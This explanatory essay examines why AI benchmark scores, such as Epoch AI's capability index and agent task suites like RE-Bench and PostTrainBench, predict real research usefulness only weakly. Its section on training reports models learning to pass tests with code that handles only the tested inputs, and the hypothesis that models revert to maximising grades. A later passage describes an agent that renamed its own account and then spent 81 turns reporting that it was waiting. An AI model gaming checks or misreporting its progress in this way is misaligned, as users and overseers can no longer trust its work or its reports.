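Epoch AI's essay on "Claudiness" used principal component analysis to see what a single number misses. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that explains the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that explains the most of what remains. The first component explained about half the variation. All its weights were positive and most were similar in size, as expected of a general factor.

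The second component in Epoch AI's analysis was much smaller, and only just distinguishable from what random data would give. Its largest positive weights were on tests in which agents do office work or operate a computer, and its negative weights were on video and visual tests and FrontierMath Tier 4. Models that score high on this component are better at agentic tasks, and worse at vision and hard mathematics, than their general level suggests. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

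This small component may matter more to researchers than its size suggests. If two models have the same overall index, a researcher who wants an agent to run forty experiments overnight could reasonably choose one, while a researcher who wants help with a difficult lemma could choose the other.

Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. It keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index, then re-estimates each model's ability using only its scores in one field. A model with a general index of 155 and a mathematics index of 160 does as well on mathematics tests as expected of a model with a general index of 160. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (late 2026) reports general indices of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics,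 but its 164 in software engineering was below Fable 5.1's 167.

These figures change as Epoch AI adds results and re-estimates the index, and a gap of two or three points is small. The older models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 147.1 and 144.6, with 90% intervals of 145.3 to 148.5 and 142.6 to 147.3. Those intervals overlap, even though the gap between the two models is larger than the overall gap between Astra and Fable 5.1. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so a two-point lead equals roughly seven weeks of progress.

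The sub-indices can rest on as few as two benchmarks. They can't show whether AI is improving faster in mathematics or in software, because Epoch AI's method scales every field to rise at the pace of the general index. They do show one company's models consistently departing from their overall level. *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (Epoch AI, May 2026) found that, through most generations, Claude models had done better in software than their general index implied. Their shortfall in mathematics may be closing, since Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both scored within a point of their general index in that field. A profile found in one year's models may therefore not hold for the next year's.

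Even within one type of work, a new model can get better in one respect and worse in another, and a combined score would show only the net change. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found that on long office-style tasks, Astra's analysis was better than GPT-5.6 Sol's but its presentation was worse.

### Choosing between two leading models

Most correlations between benchmarks are calculated across models of very different strength, but a researcher usually chooses among the best few. METR's time-horizon results, for example, cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any test would rank those two correctly. Epoch AI warns that such wide ranges help explain the high correlations for time horizons and FrontierMath, on which current models do differ.

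Statisticians call the effect range restriction, and a short derivation shows how large it can be. Suppose that benchmark score *X* and usefulness *Y* have a correlation of *r* across all models. Measure both in standard deviations from their averages, so that each has a variance of 1. The best straight-line prediction of *Y* is then *rX*, and whatever the score can't predict is scatter *e* around that line:

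*Y* = *rX* + *e*, with var(*e*) = 1 − *r*²

Now keep only the leading models, and let the standard deviation of their scores be *u*, which is less than 1. If the line and the scatter stay the same, then within this group

var(*Y*) = *r*²*u*² + 1 − *r*² and cov(*X*, *Y*) = *ru*²

The new correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations:

*r*′ = *ru*² / (*u*√(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)) = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

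With *r* = 0.9 and *u* = 0.3, *r*′ = 0.27/√0.2629, or about 0.53. The score then accounts for 81% of the variation in usefulness across all models but only 28% among the leaders. If *r* is instead 0.73, the median correlation between Epoch AI's benchmarks, *r*′ is about 0.31.

A point on the benchmark is still worth as much as before. The leaders simply have fewer points between them, while the scatter is as wide as ever. For two particular models whose scores differ by *d*, the expected difference in usefulness is *rd*, and the scatter in that difference has a standard deviation of √(2(1 − *r*²)). If the scatter follows a bell curve, the chance that the higher scorer is the more useful model depends on the ratio of the two. With *r* = 0.9, the chances are:

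| Gap in score, in standard deviations across all models | Chance that the higher scorer is more useful |
|---|---|
| 2 | 99.8% |
| 1 | 93% |
| 0.3 | 67% |
| 0.1 | 56% |

A researcher who is replacing a model from three years ago can rely on the benchmark. If she is choosing between two leading models whose scores are a tenth of a standard deviation apart, it is little better than chance. That gap predicts a difference in usefulness of 0.09 standard deviations, while the scatter around the prediction is typically about 0.6 in either direction. One model may therefore be considerably better for her work, and she would learn more about which one by trying both on a few of her own tasks than by comparing such close scores.

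Real leading models are close enough together for this to apply. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues found the top ten within about 0.2 units of one another, roughly a fifth of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The derivation assumes the scatter is the same at the top as elsewhere, which may be wrong. If the leading companies are specialising in different things, the scatter among their models is wider and the score predicts even less.

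### Tests of prediction on new tasks

The strongest evidence that scores predict other scores comes from Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*. They ran 65 models on 109,564 questions from 163 tasks, then tested how few answers they needed from a new model to predict its other results. In each of 20 rounds, they used 55 models to learn what the questions had in common and kept the other ten for testing. Their equation resembles the one behind the ECI, but it applies to individual questions and gives each model three abilities besides the general one. Questions differ in how much they draw on each of those three.

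A program chose the questions one at a time, based on the model's earlier answers. After 16 questions, it predicted the model's scores on 112 other tasks with an average error of less than seven percentage points. After 128 questions, the error was below six points. Drawing questions from more kinds of task improved the predictions, even when that meant fewer questions from each. When the program also considered how many tokens each question used, it needed 22,000 tokens instead of 141,000 to get the error down to seven points.

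If 16 questions can predict a new model's scores on 112 tasks it has never attempted, those tasks can't be measuring 112 unrelated things. But the method relied on results from 55 other models that had already attempted the tasks. Those results showed how hard each question was and which abilities it drew on, and nobody has that information about the experiment a chemist is planning for next month. The main analysis also left out reasoning models, which the chemist would probably use, although a preliminary check suggested that the results carry over to them. An average error of seven points is large when the leading models are within four points of one another, as they are on GPQA Diamond.

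In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested whether scores on four popular commonsense benchmarks predicted performance on eight other tasks that should also need common sense. A typical benchmark task is choosing a plausible continuation of an everyday scene. The eight other tasks included working out what a character wrongly believes, recognising an indirect request, and spotting a physically impossible story. They tested 23 open models from six families, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. As controls, they added three benchmarks that measure other things, including GPQA Diamond.

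The benchmarks predicted performance well on two of the eight tasks, false beliefs and physical plausibility. Results for the other six were weak or depended on the scoring method, and some correlations were negative for one kind of implied meaning. A model's rank moved by an average of six places out of 23 between a benchmark and a task. The top three models on a benchmark were rarely the top three on a task. The average overlap between the two lists, measured as the number of models on both divided by the number on at least one, never exceeded 0.25. Two lists that share one model score 0.2.

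Range restriction probably doesn't explain this result, since the models varied so much in size. Several test sets were small, one with only 31 items, which may be part of the explanation. Once Gevers and Daelemans adjusted for model size, family and the control benchmarks, no correlation was statistically significant. But with 23 models, this check could easily miss a real effect. In a separate test, they trained a predictor on five model families and applied it to the sixth. Commonsense scores improved its predictions for false beliefs and physical plausibility.

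The same study also found that benchmarks from the same domain as a task predicted it no better overall than benchmarks from other domains. WinoGrande had a correlation of 0.88 with the false-belief task, while a version with questions rephrased to make shortcuts harder had a correlation of 0.35. Choosing a benchmark for its domain or its resistance to shortcuts may therefore not help a researcher predict her own results any better. The study tested older models on everyday reasoning, though, so science benchmarks may not behave the same way.

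*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) reports a smaller test of this kind, on agents. In the IBM-led competition, entrants built agents to look after industrial equipment such as chillers, for example by diagnosing faults and writing work orders. The organisers compared scores on a public leaderboard with scores on a hidden evaluation, and found a rank correlation of −0.13 on the execution track. On the planning track, public scores levelled off at 72.73%, so they did little to separate the best entries.

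Clauday's *The leaderboards agents top don't predict the work they fail*, a blog post about a related IBM-led paper, calls the public and hidden rankings slightly anti-correlated, but with only 13 pairs of scores, the correlation is too weak to support that. If there were no relationship, chance would produce a correlation at least that far from zero 71% of the time. By a standard approximation, the true value could lie anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5, so a strong positive relationship is unlikely. One possible reason is that teams can adjust their agents after seeing a public score, and some of those adjustments help only on the public tasks.

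The same post reports that the language model judges scored 0.61 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Human graders scored between 0.74 and 0.82 on the same samples. Inconsistent grading alone weakens correlations. If two sets of marks each have a reliability of 0.61, meaning that 61% of their variation is real and the rest is noise, their correlation will be only about 0.61 even when the underlying qualities are perfectly correlated.

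### Order without distances

A benchmark could rank models perfectly without showing how far apart they are. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that any claim about the size of an improvement needs an interval scale, on which one unit always stands for the same amount. Degrees Celsius work this way for temperature, but AI capability has no equivalent. Someone who gets six out of ten questions right on a mathematics test isn't necessarily 50% better at mathematics than someone who gets four. Elo ratings, which come from head-to-head comparisons, have a clear meaning only in terms of winning those comparisons. Lewis compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100.

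The ECI equation itself shows why. Define a new ability *A* = *e*<sup>*C*</sup> and a new difficulty *B* = *e*<sup>*D*</sup>. For a benchmark with a slope of 1, the expected score becomes

σ(*C* − *D*) = *A* / (*A* + *B*)

The three models with abilities of 1, 3 and 5 now have abilities of about 2.7, 20 and 148. Their expected scores on the benchmark of difficulty 3 are still 12%, 50% and 88%. The two gaps between the models were equal on the first scale, but on the second the upper gap is more than seven times the lower one. Both scales predict every score equally well, so no amount of benchmark results can show which one has the true distances.

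The choice of scale affects how people describe progress. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, which is steady growth on their scale. On the exponential scale, the same models improved by about 73% a year, so the gains get bigger every year. The researchers have a practical reason to prefer their own scale, because ability measured on it rises linearly with the logarithm of the time horizon. But this relationship also makes the top ten models look less alike, since by their formula a gap of 0.2 units corresponds to tasks about twice as long.

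Someone deciding whether a better model is worth five times the price therefore can't rely on the gap in the index alone. Converting scores into units of ability doesn't fix the mismatch in the earlier example of models A, B and C either. With a slope of 1, the step from A to B is 0.98 units and the step from B to C is 0.81, although the second step saved the researcher more time.

A high rank on the ECI doesn't mean that a model is good enough to be given the work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that even the two top-ranked models fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. Epoch AI plots a curve for each benchmark to show what score to expect from a model at each ECI level. A researcher would need a similar curve for her own work, showing the share of a model's jobs she accepts at each level, and she would have to grade some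 jobs to draw it.

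## Why strong test scores may not carry over to careful technical work

Researchers have proposed several reasons why models with top scores, such as the two that Hong found inadequate at Epoch AI, can fall short at ordinary technical work. Several of these reasons may apply to the same failed job, and they differ in how easily a developer or user could fix the problem.

### Complete questions and incomplete jobs

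A GPQA Diamond question contains everything a solver needs apart from knowledge of the subject. A researcher who asks an agent to find out whether deleting duplicates from its training data helps a language model might not say how large an effect would be worth reporting, or that her team stopped trusting one of its datasets last spring. A colleague would know these things or ask. Timothy B. Lee argues in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that most benchmarks use well-defined, self-contained tasks that are easy to verify. Tasks at work depend on other tasks and other people, their goals can change along the way, and people may disagree afterwards about whether someone did the job well.

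More realistic tests still supply most of this information. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, uses tasks from 44 occupations that take an expert seven hours on average. Each prompt gives the full context, and the model gets one attempt and cannot ask questions. Models did worse when the researchers gave them less context.

One reply is that users can supply what is missing. MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and the evaluator METR, shows how well agents can do with that help. An agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, but it can read the documentation and run a working copy to settle any doubt about what the program should do. Clark (2026) reports that 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run, and four more had a run above 99%. The best single model scored 56% overall, according to *The Epoch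 Brief* (2026).

A researcher who can write an equally complete specification should therefore find an agent much more useful. But in the study of duplicates, by the time the team has chosen a fair comparison and decided what result would change its mind, it has done much of the hard thinking itself.

### Training on work that a program can check

Developers train recent models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Scoring is easy for code with unit tests and mathematics problems with known answers, but no program can score whether an experiment was worth running, so models get less practice at deciding that.

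The same training can also teach a model to pursue the score itself. An agent can pass a set of tests by fixing a fault or by writing code that handles only the tested inputs. If both solutions pass, training rewards both. MINT Research's *Frontier Model Risks and Assurance* (2026) describes a proposal by the blogger nostalgebraist that certain features of a prompt, such as an explicit goal or a prominent score, make it resemble a graded exercise. The model may then revert to behaviour learned in training, where maximising the grade mattered more than the broader intent of the task. If this is right, a model may behave differently on a benchmark than in a laboratory. This is still a hypothesis, and nobody has measured how many failures in research it explains.

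Skills learned on work that a program can check may also transfer to other work. Burnham says on Epoch AI's podcast that coding agents seem useful on many tasks that don't obviously resemble benchmark tasks, but adds that companies may have trained them on far more kinds of task than outsiders can see. The theorems of 2026 don't settle whether skills transfer, because mathematics is one of the fields where programs can check the most work.

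### Training towards known tests

A developer can raise a score without leaking any questions by training on tasks that resemble the test. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares this to schooling organised around exams. Scores affect purchases and investment, so companies have reason to care about small differences. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI changed some of Astra's figures between the first and final versions of its launch announcement. OpenAI replied that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates. The episode shows that companies watch these numbers closely, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI trained towards the tests.

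Song and colleagues looked for signs that models had memorized test material. They gave several models 100 multiple-choice questions under two conditions. In the control condition, one copy of the model passed the question on as fully as it could, and a second copy answered. In the other condition, one or more copies each deleted part of the question, reworded it and added irrelevant material, and the answering copy saw only these damaged versions. Many models scored higher on the damaged questions in some settings, even though the damage shouldn't make a question easier. The researchers attribute the higher scores to the fragments, which they say together triggered recall of similar material from training.

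There are more innocent explanations. One of several rewordings might make a question clearer, or a copy might include its own view of the answer in its rewording. With only 100 questions, a gain of a few points could also be luck. The audit gives reason to suspect that particular scores are inflated, but it can't show by how much.

Training towards a test can also produce real skill, just as a student who practises for a well-designed exam learns some of the subject. That skill should help users whose work resembles the test but do little for others. Keeping the questions private doesn't fully solve this problem because, as Burnham points out, a company may happen to have bought training tasks that closely resemble a hidden benchmark.

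### Small errors over many steps

Suppose that a job takes fifty steps and an agent gets each one right 98% of the time. If errors are independent and a single uncorrected error ruins the result, the agent succeeds with probability 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 36%. If it catches and repairs nine in ten of its errors, only 0.2% of steps leave a lasting error, and success rises to 0.998<sup>50</sup>, or about 90%. With an error rate of *e* per step and a share *r* of errors repaired, the chance of success over *n* steps is

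success = (1 − *e*(1 − *r*))<sup>*n*</sup>

| Accuracy per step | Errors repaired | Success over 50 steps | Success over 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | none | 36% | 2% |
| 99% | none | 61% | 13% |
| 98% | nine in ten | 90% | 67% |
| 99% | nine in ten | 95% | 82% |

On long jobs, an agent that gets 1% of steps wrong and repairs nothing does much worse than one that gets 2% wrong but checks its work well. A test of single steps would rank the first agent higher, at 99% against 98%.

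Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same arithmetic in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. If an agent never corrects its errors, the number of steps it can complete with probability *s* is ln *s* / ln *p*, where *p* is its accuracy per step. For a 50% chance of success, that is 34 steps at 98% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 346 at 99.8%. When scores on a short test are already high, small further gains can therefore mean large gains on long tasks.

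"The Illusion of Diminishing Returns" tested only how reliably models execute simple steps. A model received a list of words with a number for each, and in every turn it had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns it had the right total less than half the time. The researchers then planted errors in the record of earlier turns, and models made more new errors as the share of planted ones rose. Models that reason before answering largely avoided this effect, and GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. Errors in routine execution therefore probably explain less of the gap between test scores and careful technical work for current models than they did for earlier ones.

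Research agents also have to notice when one of their beliefs is wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

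In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues analysed, the original error typically came about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A Claude model annotated the runs. The sample leaves out every run in which an agent caught its mistake and recovered, so these figures can't be used to estimate *r*. They do suggest that agents often had the information they needed to repair more of their errors.

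Real success rates don't closely follow the simple multiplication. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared ten models and found that average success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, then levelled off at 52.1% on very long ones. Ord (2025) suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that the data fit well with a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human, so that doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. He later concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the risk probably falls as the agent proceeds.

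Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that success rates at different task lengths can't establish that an agent's risk of failure falls as it works through a task. Suppose half of all tasks carry a constant 1% risk of failure per hour and the other half a constant 50% risk. Across all tasks, the risk is about 25% in the first hour and about 1% in the tenth, because almost every agent still on track by then has one of the easy tasks. Distinguishing a falling risk within tasks from a mix of easy and hard tasks requires repeated runs of the same tasks, and Zhao's analysis of such runs from METR gives no clear support for a falling risk. Researchers therefore shouldn't assume that an agent is safe to leave alone because it has started well.

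### Learning from repeated attempts

A scientist's tenth attempt at an experiment is usually better than her first. Most benchmarks don't measure whether a model improves in the same way, because each attempt starts afresh. Epoch AI built EBR-bench to test this with Earthborne Rangers, a little-known board game played mostly with cards. The benchmark uses a part of the game that takes an experienced human two to four hours, in which players explore a wilderness and can complete up to 21 objectives.

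Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported the results at launch in July. Agents played the game 10 or 30 times, took notes, and knew that only the last fifth of their games would count. Their scores stayed roughly flat, far below an expert human's 20 objectives. Damage, called fatigue, uses up the player's cards, and the day ends when the cards run out. An expert took about 0.6 points of fatigue per round, compared with 2.1 for both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.5 for random play. The agents also tried few of the possible decks, despite having plenty of practice games. Giving them a strategy guide written by an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so poor notes can't have been the whole problem.

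Within three months, Astra got a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to Epoch AI's page on its researcher Benjamin Ou. The best human player had used the card too, but Epoch AI banned the card because it let players bypass much of the strategy the benchmark was meant to test. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that, since Astra's release, frontier models have averaged above the median human and occasionally matched the best human.

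A model can score high without learning if it starts out better at the game. Epoch AI therefore compares each model's score after eight practice games with its score without practice. In July, the difference was around zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one setting, and other leading models gained two or three.

An outside auditor, Generality Labs, had objected that the setup made learning unnecessarily hard, partly because of how agents kept notes and summarized earlier context. Results from ARC-AGI-3 suggest that memory matters. ARC Prize found that Astra carried forward unusually precise notes about the rules and its unfinished plans. OpenAI's scaffold, which greatly raised Astra's score, preserves the model's reasoning between requests so that it can reuse earlier work, as the programmer Simon Willison explains. As of late 2026, models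 now learn something from their own attempts, and how much they learn depends heavily on the memory that the scaffold gives them.

### The cost of checking

Checking can use up all the time that a model saves, as it did with models A, B and C in the earlier example. A short formula gives the saving in general. Suppose that a task takes a researcher *H* hours by hand, that checking the model's version takes *c* hours, and that the model succeeds with probability *p*. If her checks catch every failure and she redoes failed work from scratch, she spends *c* + (1 − *p*)*H* hours on average. Compared with doing the task herself, she saves

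*H* − *c* − (1 − *p*)*H* = *pH* − *c*

If a model succeeds 65% of the time on a ten-hour task, and checking its work takes three hours, using it saves three and a half hours on average. If checking takes seven hours, using the model adds half an hour on average.

OpenAI announced that models could complete GDPval tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. But Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, notes that experts needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 to review a model's version. If half the outputs are acceptable and the expert redoes the rest, the expert saves an average of 93 minutes per task and works about 1.3 times as fast. GDPval's own estimate of the speedup from GPT-5, after review and rework, is 1.12 to 1.39 times. By Lijo's calculation, even a perfect model couldn't make experts more than 3.6 times as fast if they reviewed every output.

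Checks also miss things, and people choose how carefully to check. In Lijo's model of this choice, finding a defect takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and a missed defect wastes ten hours later. Checking therefore saves time only if more than about 0.85% of drafts are defective. Above that level, a worker who knows how often the AI errs will check less and finish sooner when given a better AI, but will let through the same share of defects as before. A worker who believes the AI errs ten times less often than it does appears to save about 12 minutes per task, but ends up 33.5 minutes behind once the time lost to the extra defects is included.

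Lijo tested the last prediction on an AI reviewer that checked short briefs against company filings. When he understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. People may respond differently, but if they do the same, a near-perfect benchmark score could lead to worse research because users would skip checks on work that the benchmark never covered. A user would need 352 checked drafts of the relevant kind with no defects to show with 95% confidence that a model's error rate is below 0.85%.

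However, tests, links to sources and formal proofs can make checking much easier, which reduces *c*. In Lijo's model, easier checking reduces the number of undetected defects. Better accuracy alone doesn't do this until the AI is good enough to use unchecked.

### Burnham and Adamczewski on GPQA Diamond

Burnham and Adamczewski disagree about how much of the gap between test scores and performance on technical work comes from readers expecting too much of the scores. Burnham argues that a score supports conclusions only about tasks like those in the test, so GPQA Diamond cannot show how much a model helps a working scientist. He applies the same reasoning to GDPval. Its name suggests the whole economy, but in each task the model is given the documents and produces a file.

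Adamczewski was surprised that progress on GPQA Diamond changed the economy so little, and he sees his surprise as part of a pattern. People design a test to capture something broad, models do well on it, and the models then prove less useful than expected. He accepts that he was naive, but he suspects that long, real-world work is inherently hard to fit into a benchmark, so more realistic tests may also disappoint people. He also asks what counts as a task "like" those in the test.

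That question exposes a weakness in Burnham's rule. In the commonsense study described earlier, benchmarks predicted performance on only two of eight tasks that seemed to need the same ability, so apparent similarity isn't enough to show that a score will carry over. The rule also applies to little of a chemist's daily work. She could use it to justify asking a model which of four mechanisms explains a stated result, but not why yesterday's yield fell, because she may not yet know which facts matter.

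Adamczewski's argument rests partly on missing economic effects, which can be missing for other reasons. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity took years or decades to spread through the economy. Burnham adds that the money now flowing into AI is itself a large effect. The time needed to check a model's work may also explain the delay. Suppose checking takes half as long as doing the job, and unsound work has to be redone. A model would then save no time if half of its real work were sound, but 45% if 95% were. Usefulness could therefore lag well behind scores and then rise quickly, even if nothing were wrong with the test.

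Slow adoption can't explain Hong's result, though, because Epoch AI tried the models directly on its own work. This supports Adamczewski's view. MirrorCode supports Burnham's, since agents that do well on it really are rebuilding programs from a complete specification, as the benchmark describes. Burnham is right about which conclusions a score can support, and Adamczewski is right to expect disappointment when people draw broader ones. If Burnham is right, the gap between scores and usefulness should shrink as test tasks come closer to real ones. Adamczewski would probably expect some of it to remain even when the tasks look just like the job.

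## Test suites in which agents carry out whole tasks

In an agent task suite, an agent gets files, tools and several hours to produce something like a program, a trained model or a spreadsheet. This is much closer to a researcher's job than answering a GPQA Diamond question, so the results are relevant to the disagreement between Burnham and Adamczewski.

### One run, from the task files to the score

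METR built RE-Bench to test whether agents could do the work of expert AI researchers. The benchmark has seven research-engineering problems (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, *RE-Bench*). One is to fine-tune the old language model GPT-2 to answer questions, and another is to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor.

Each participant, human or AI, gets written instructions, a starting solution, a machine with one to six H100s (processors that laboratories use to train models) and a way to score progress. On the kernel problem, the participant can repeatedly time the kernel and rewrite parts of it until the deadline. An agent does this through its scaffold, which runs the model's commands and returns the output to the model. The score depends on how fast a correct kernel runs, so nobody has to judge the code.

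METR had 61 experts make 71 eight-hour attempts at the problems under the same conditions as the agents. The problems were difficult but feasible, since 82% of the attempts scored above zero and 24% matched or beat METR's own strong solution.

METR compared people with agents by giving both the same total time per problem and keeping the best score from several attempts. A total of 32 hours, for example, could be four eight-hour attempts by different experts or sixteen two-hour runs of an agent. The agents ran on o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models from 2024. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high.

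Keeping only the best attempt favours workers whose scores vary widely. Suppose an agent scores 1 on a tenth of its runs and 0 on the rest, while a person scores 0.5 every time. The agent's average is only 0.1, but its expected best score over sixteen runs is 1 − 0.9<sup>16</sup>, or about 0.81. The real agents were somewhat like this. Most of their solutions scored close to zero, but they submitted new ones more than ten times as fast as the experts and occasionally found a very good one. On the kernel problem, both models beat all nine experts. As with pass@k, the best attempt is useful only if the researcher can recognise it.

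Wijk and colleagues add that their problems are smaller than real research engineering, with clearer goals and quicker feedback, which may overstate the agents' abilities. However, comparing agents and experts over equal hours may understate those abilities, because an agent's hour costs much less than an expert's.

Another suite, *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), gave Claude Opus 4.5 ten hours on one H100 GPU to improve the performance of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. The log shows that the agent listed its tasks, checked the clock and tested Gemma on 20 exercises before training it. Gemma solved none. The agent searched the web for a dataset and wrote a training script, with a filter to keep HumanEval's own exercises out of the training data.

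The first training run used 203,178 examples and timed out after nearly six hours, when it was 38% complete. With just under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and completed a training run. The evaluation then crashed because a configuration file was missing, so the agent found and downloaded it. The model now solved 28.7% of the exercises, and a last round of training raised this to 37.3%. The whole run took 104 turns over nine hours and twenty minutes, and cost $4.62 in fees for the agent's model. A researcher would recognise most of this process, including the hours lost on the first run, but the agent is scored only on the final 37.3%.

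Scores also depend on the time limit. On PostTrainBench, agents averaged about 10% to 12% with one hour and did better with more time, although Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours. Terminal-Bench (2025), a suite of tasks done in a computer terminal, withdrew a company's leaderboard score after finding that the company had changed the time limits.

### Suites built from AI research

Five suites come closest to the work of a computational researcher, all with tasks that involve code.

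| Suite | Built by | What the agent has to do | What earns the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench | Researchers at Princeton University | Reproduce published computational studies from their code and data | Results that match the original ones |
| MLE-bench | OpenAI | Enter 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website for data-science contests | A result good enough for a medal against the human entrants |
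| PaperBench | OpenAI | Replicate 20 AI papers | Points on a rubric |
| PostTrainBench | Research institutes in Tübingen, with Thoughtful Lab | Train a small language model to do better on a given test | The trained model's result on that test |
| MLS-Bench | UC Berkeley, Princeton, Tsinghua and other universities | Improve one component of a machine-learning system | Gains over human-designed methods in several settings |

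Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that automatic scoring makes suites objective, repeatable and easy to expand, but limits them to tasks whose measure of success can be fixed in advance. Like FrontierMath, none of the five suites requires the agent to find a question worth asking. MLE-bench, for example, supplies the data and the goal of each competition. According to Rank and colleagues, agents with elaborate scaffolds had reached medal level in up to 47% of its competitions by 2025.

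PostTrainBench covers more of a project. The agent has to carry out post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model, which only continues text, into a useful assistant. It gets no starter code or data and has to choose the method itself. In each run, the agent trains one of four small models for one of seven tests. In March 2026, the models trained by the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, scored a weighted average of 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the raw models and 51.1% for the versions post-trained by their own developers.

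The weights show where that gain came from. Rank and colleagues weight each test in proportion to

1 / (developers' score − untrained score)

so a test on which the developers themselves gained little counts for more. GPQA has a gap of 27.7 points and gets about 22% of the weight. A test of function calling, in which a model has to write a request to another program in exactly the right form, has a gap of 83.5 points and gets about 7%. Opus 4.6 raised GPQA from 8.5% to 25.5%, which adds 3.8 points to the average, and function calling from 1.5% to 75.9%, which adds 5.5. Together they make up about 60% of its total gain of 15.7 points. But random guessing on GPQA earns 25%, so the agent had mostly taught the models to answer in the right format. Showing the untrained models a few worked examples, with no training at all, already brought the average to 18.1%.

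Newer agents do better. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives November results for one of the four models, Qwen3-4B. GPT-5.6 Sol raised the model's score from 4.5% to 36.5%, while the version made by Qwen3-4B's developers scored 44.8%. The agent therefore closed 79% of the gap, compared with 36% for Opus 4.6 across all four models in March. The agent's version beat the developers' at function calling, 93.5% to 84.0%, but scored only 13.6% on creative writing, compared with 49.2% for the developers' version. The comparison still favours the agents, because they train a fresh copy of the model for each test, while the developers' version has to be good at everything.

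*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to distinguish new methods from better tuning. In each of its 140 tasks, the agent may edit only one component, such as the loss function, which measures how wrong a model is. A cap on the number of parameters stops the agent from raising its score by using a bigger model. The agent sees the full code of at least three strong human methods. On each measure, the worst of these methods scores 0 and the best scores 0.5, so an agent has to score above 0.5 to improve on known work.

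The agent's method also has to work in at least three settings, and the task score is the geometric mean of the results. A method that scores 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 gets (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1)<sup>1/3</sup>, or 0.4, which is worse than the best human method. With an ordinary average it would get 0.57 and appear to be an advance. A reviewer would probably agree with the lower score, since a method that fails in one of three settings may just happen to suit the other two.

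Lyu and colleagues found that models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were far from reliably matching the human methods, and were better at tuning existing methods than inventing new ones. More computing power, more attempts and more background material did not solve the problem. Stronger models have appeared since, but the difference between tuning and inventing is still useful when deciding which part of a project to delegate.

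### MirrorCode and exact specifications

Agents have done much better on MirrorCode, where they rebuild a program from its documentation and a working copy. The programs can be large, so task length can't be the main obstacle. The working copy makes mistakes easy to find, because the agent can run both programs on the same thousand inputs and compare the outputs. Each mismatch reveals a fault while it is still easy to fix.

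The earlier formula for errors over many steps shows how much this matters. Suppose that a rebuild takes 5,000 steps and the agent gets 99% of them right. To finish with a perfect program half the time, it has to repair a share *r* of its errors such that

(1 − 0.01 × (1 − *r*))<sup>5,000</sup> = 0.5

which gives *r* = 98.6%. An agent that had to find its mistakes by rereading its own code would be unlikely to manage that, but one that can compare every output with the right answer has a realistic chance. Automatic comparison also makes repeated attempts worthwhile, because a user who has the original program can run several and keep one that matches.

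Some research work also involves reproducing what existing code does, such as moving an old analysis script to a modern language or making a simulation faster without changing its results. However, the agent will copy mistakes too. If the old script mishandles missing values, the new one should do the same, and the outputs will match perfectly. A new experiment has no original to compare with, so a high MirrorCode score is weak evidence about that kind of work.

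### Suites drawn from paid work

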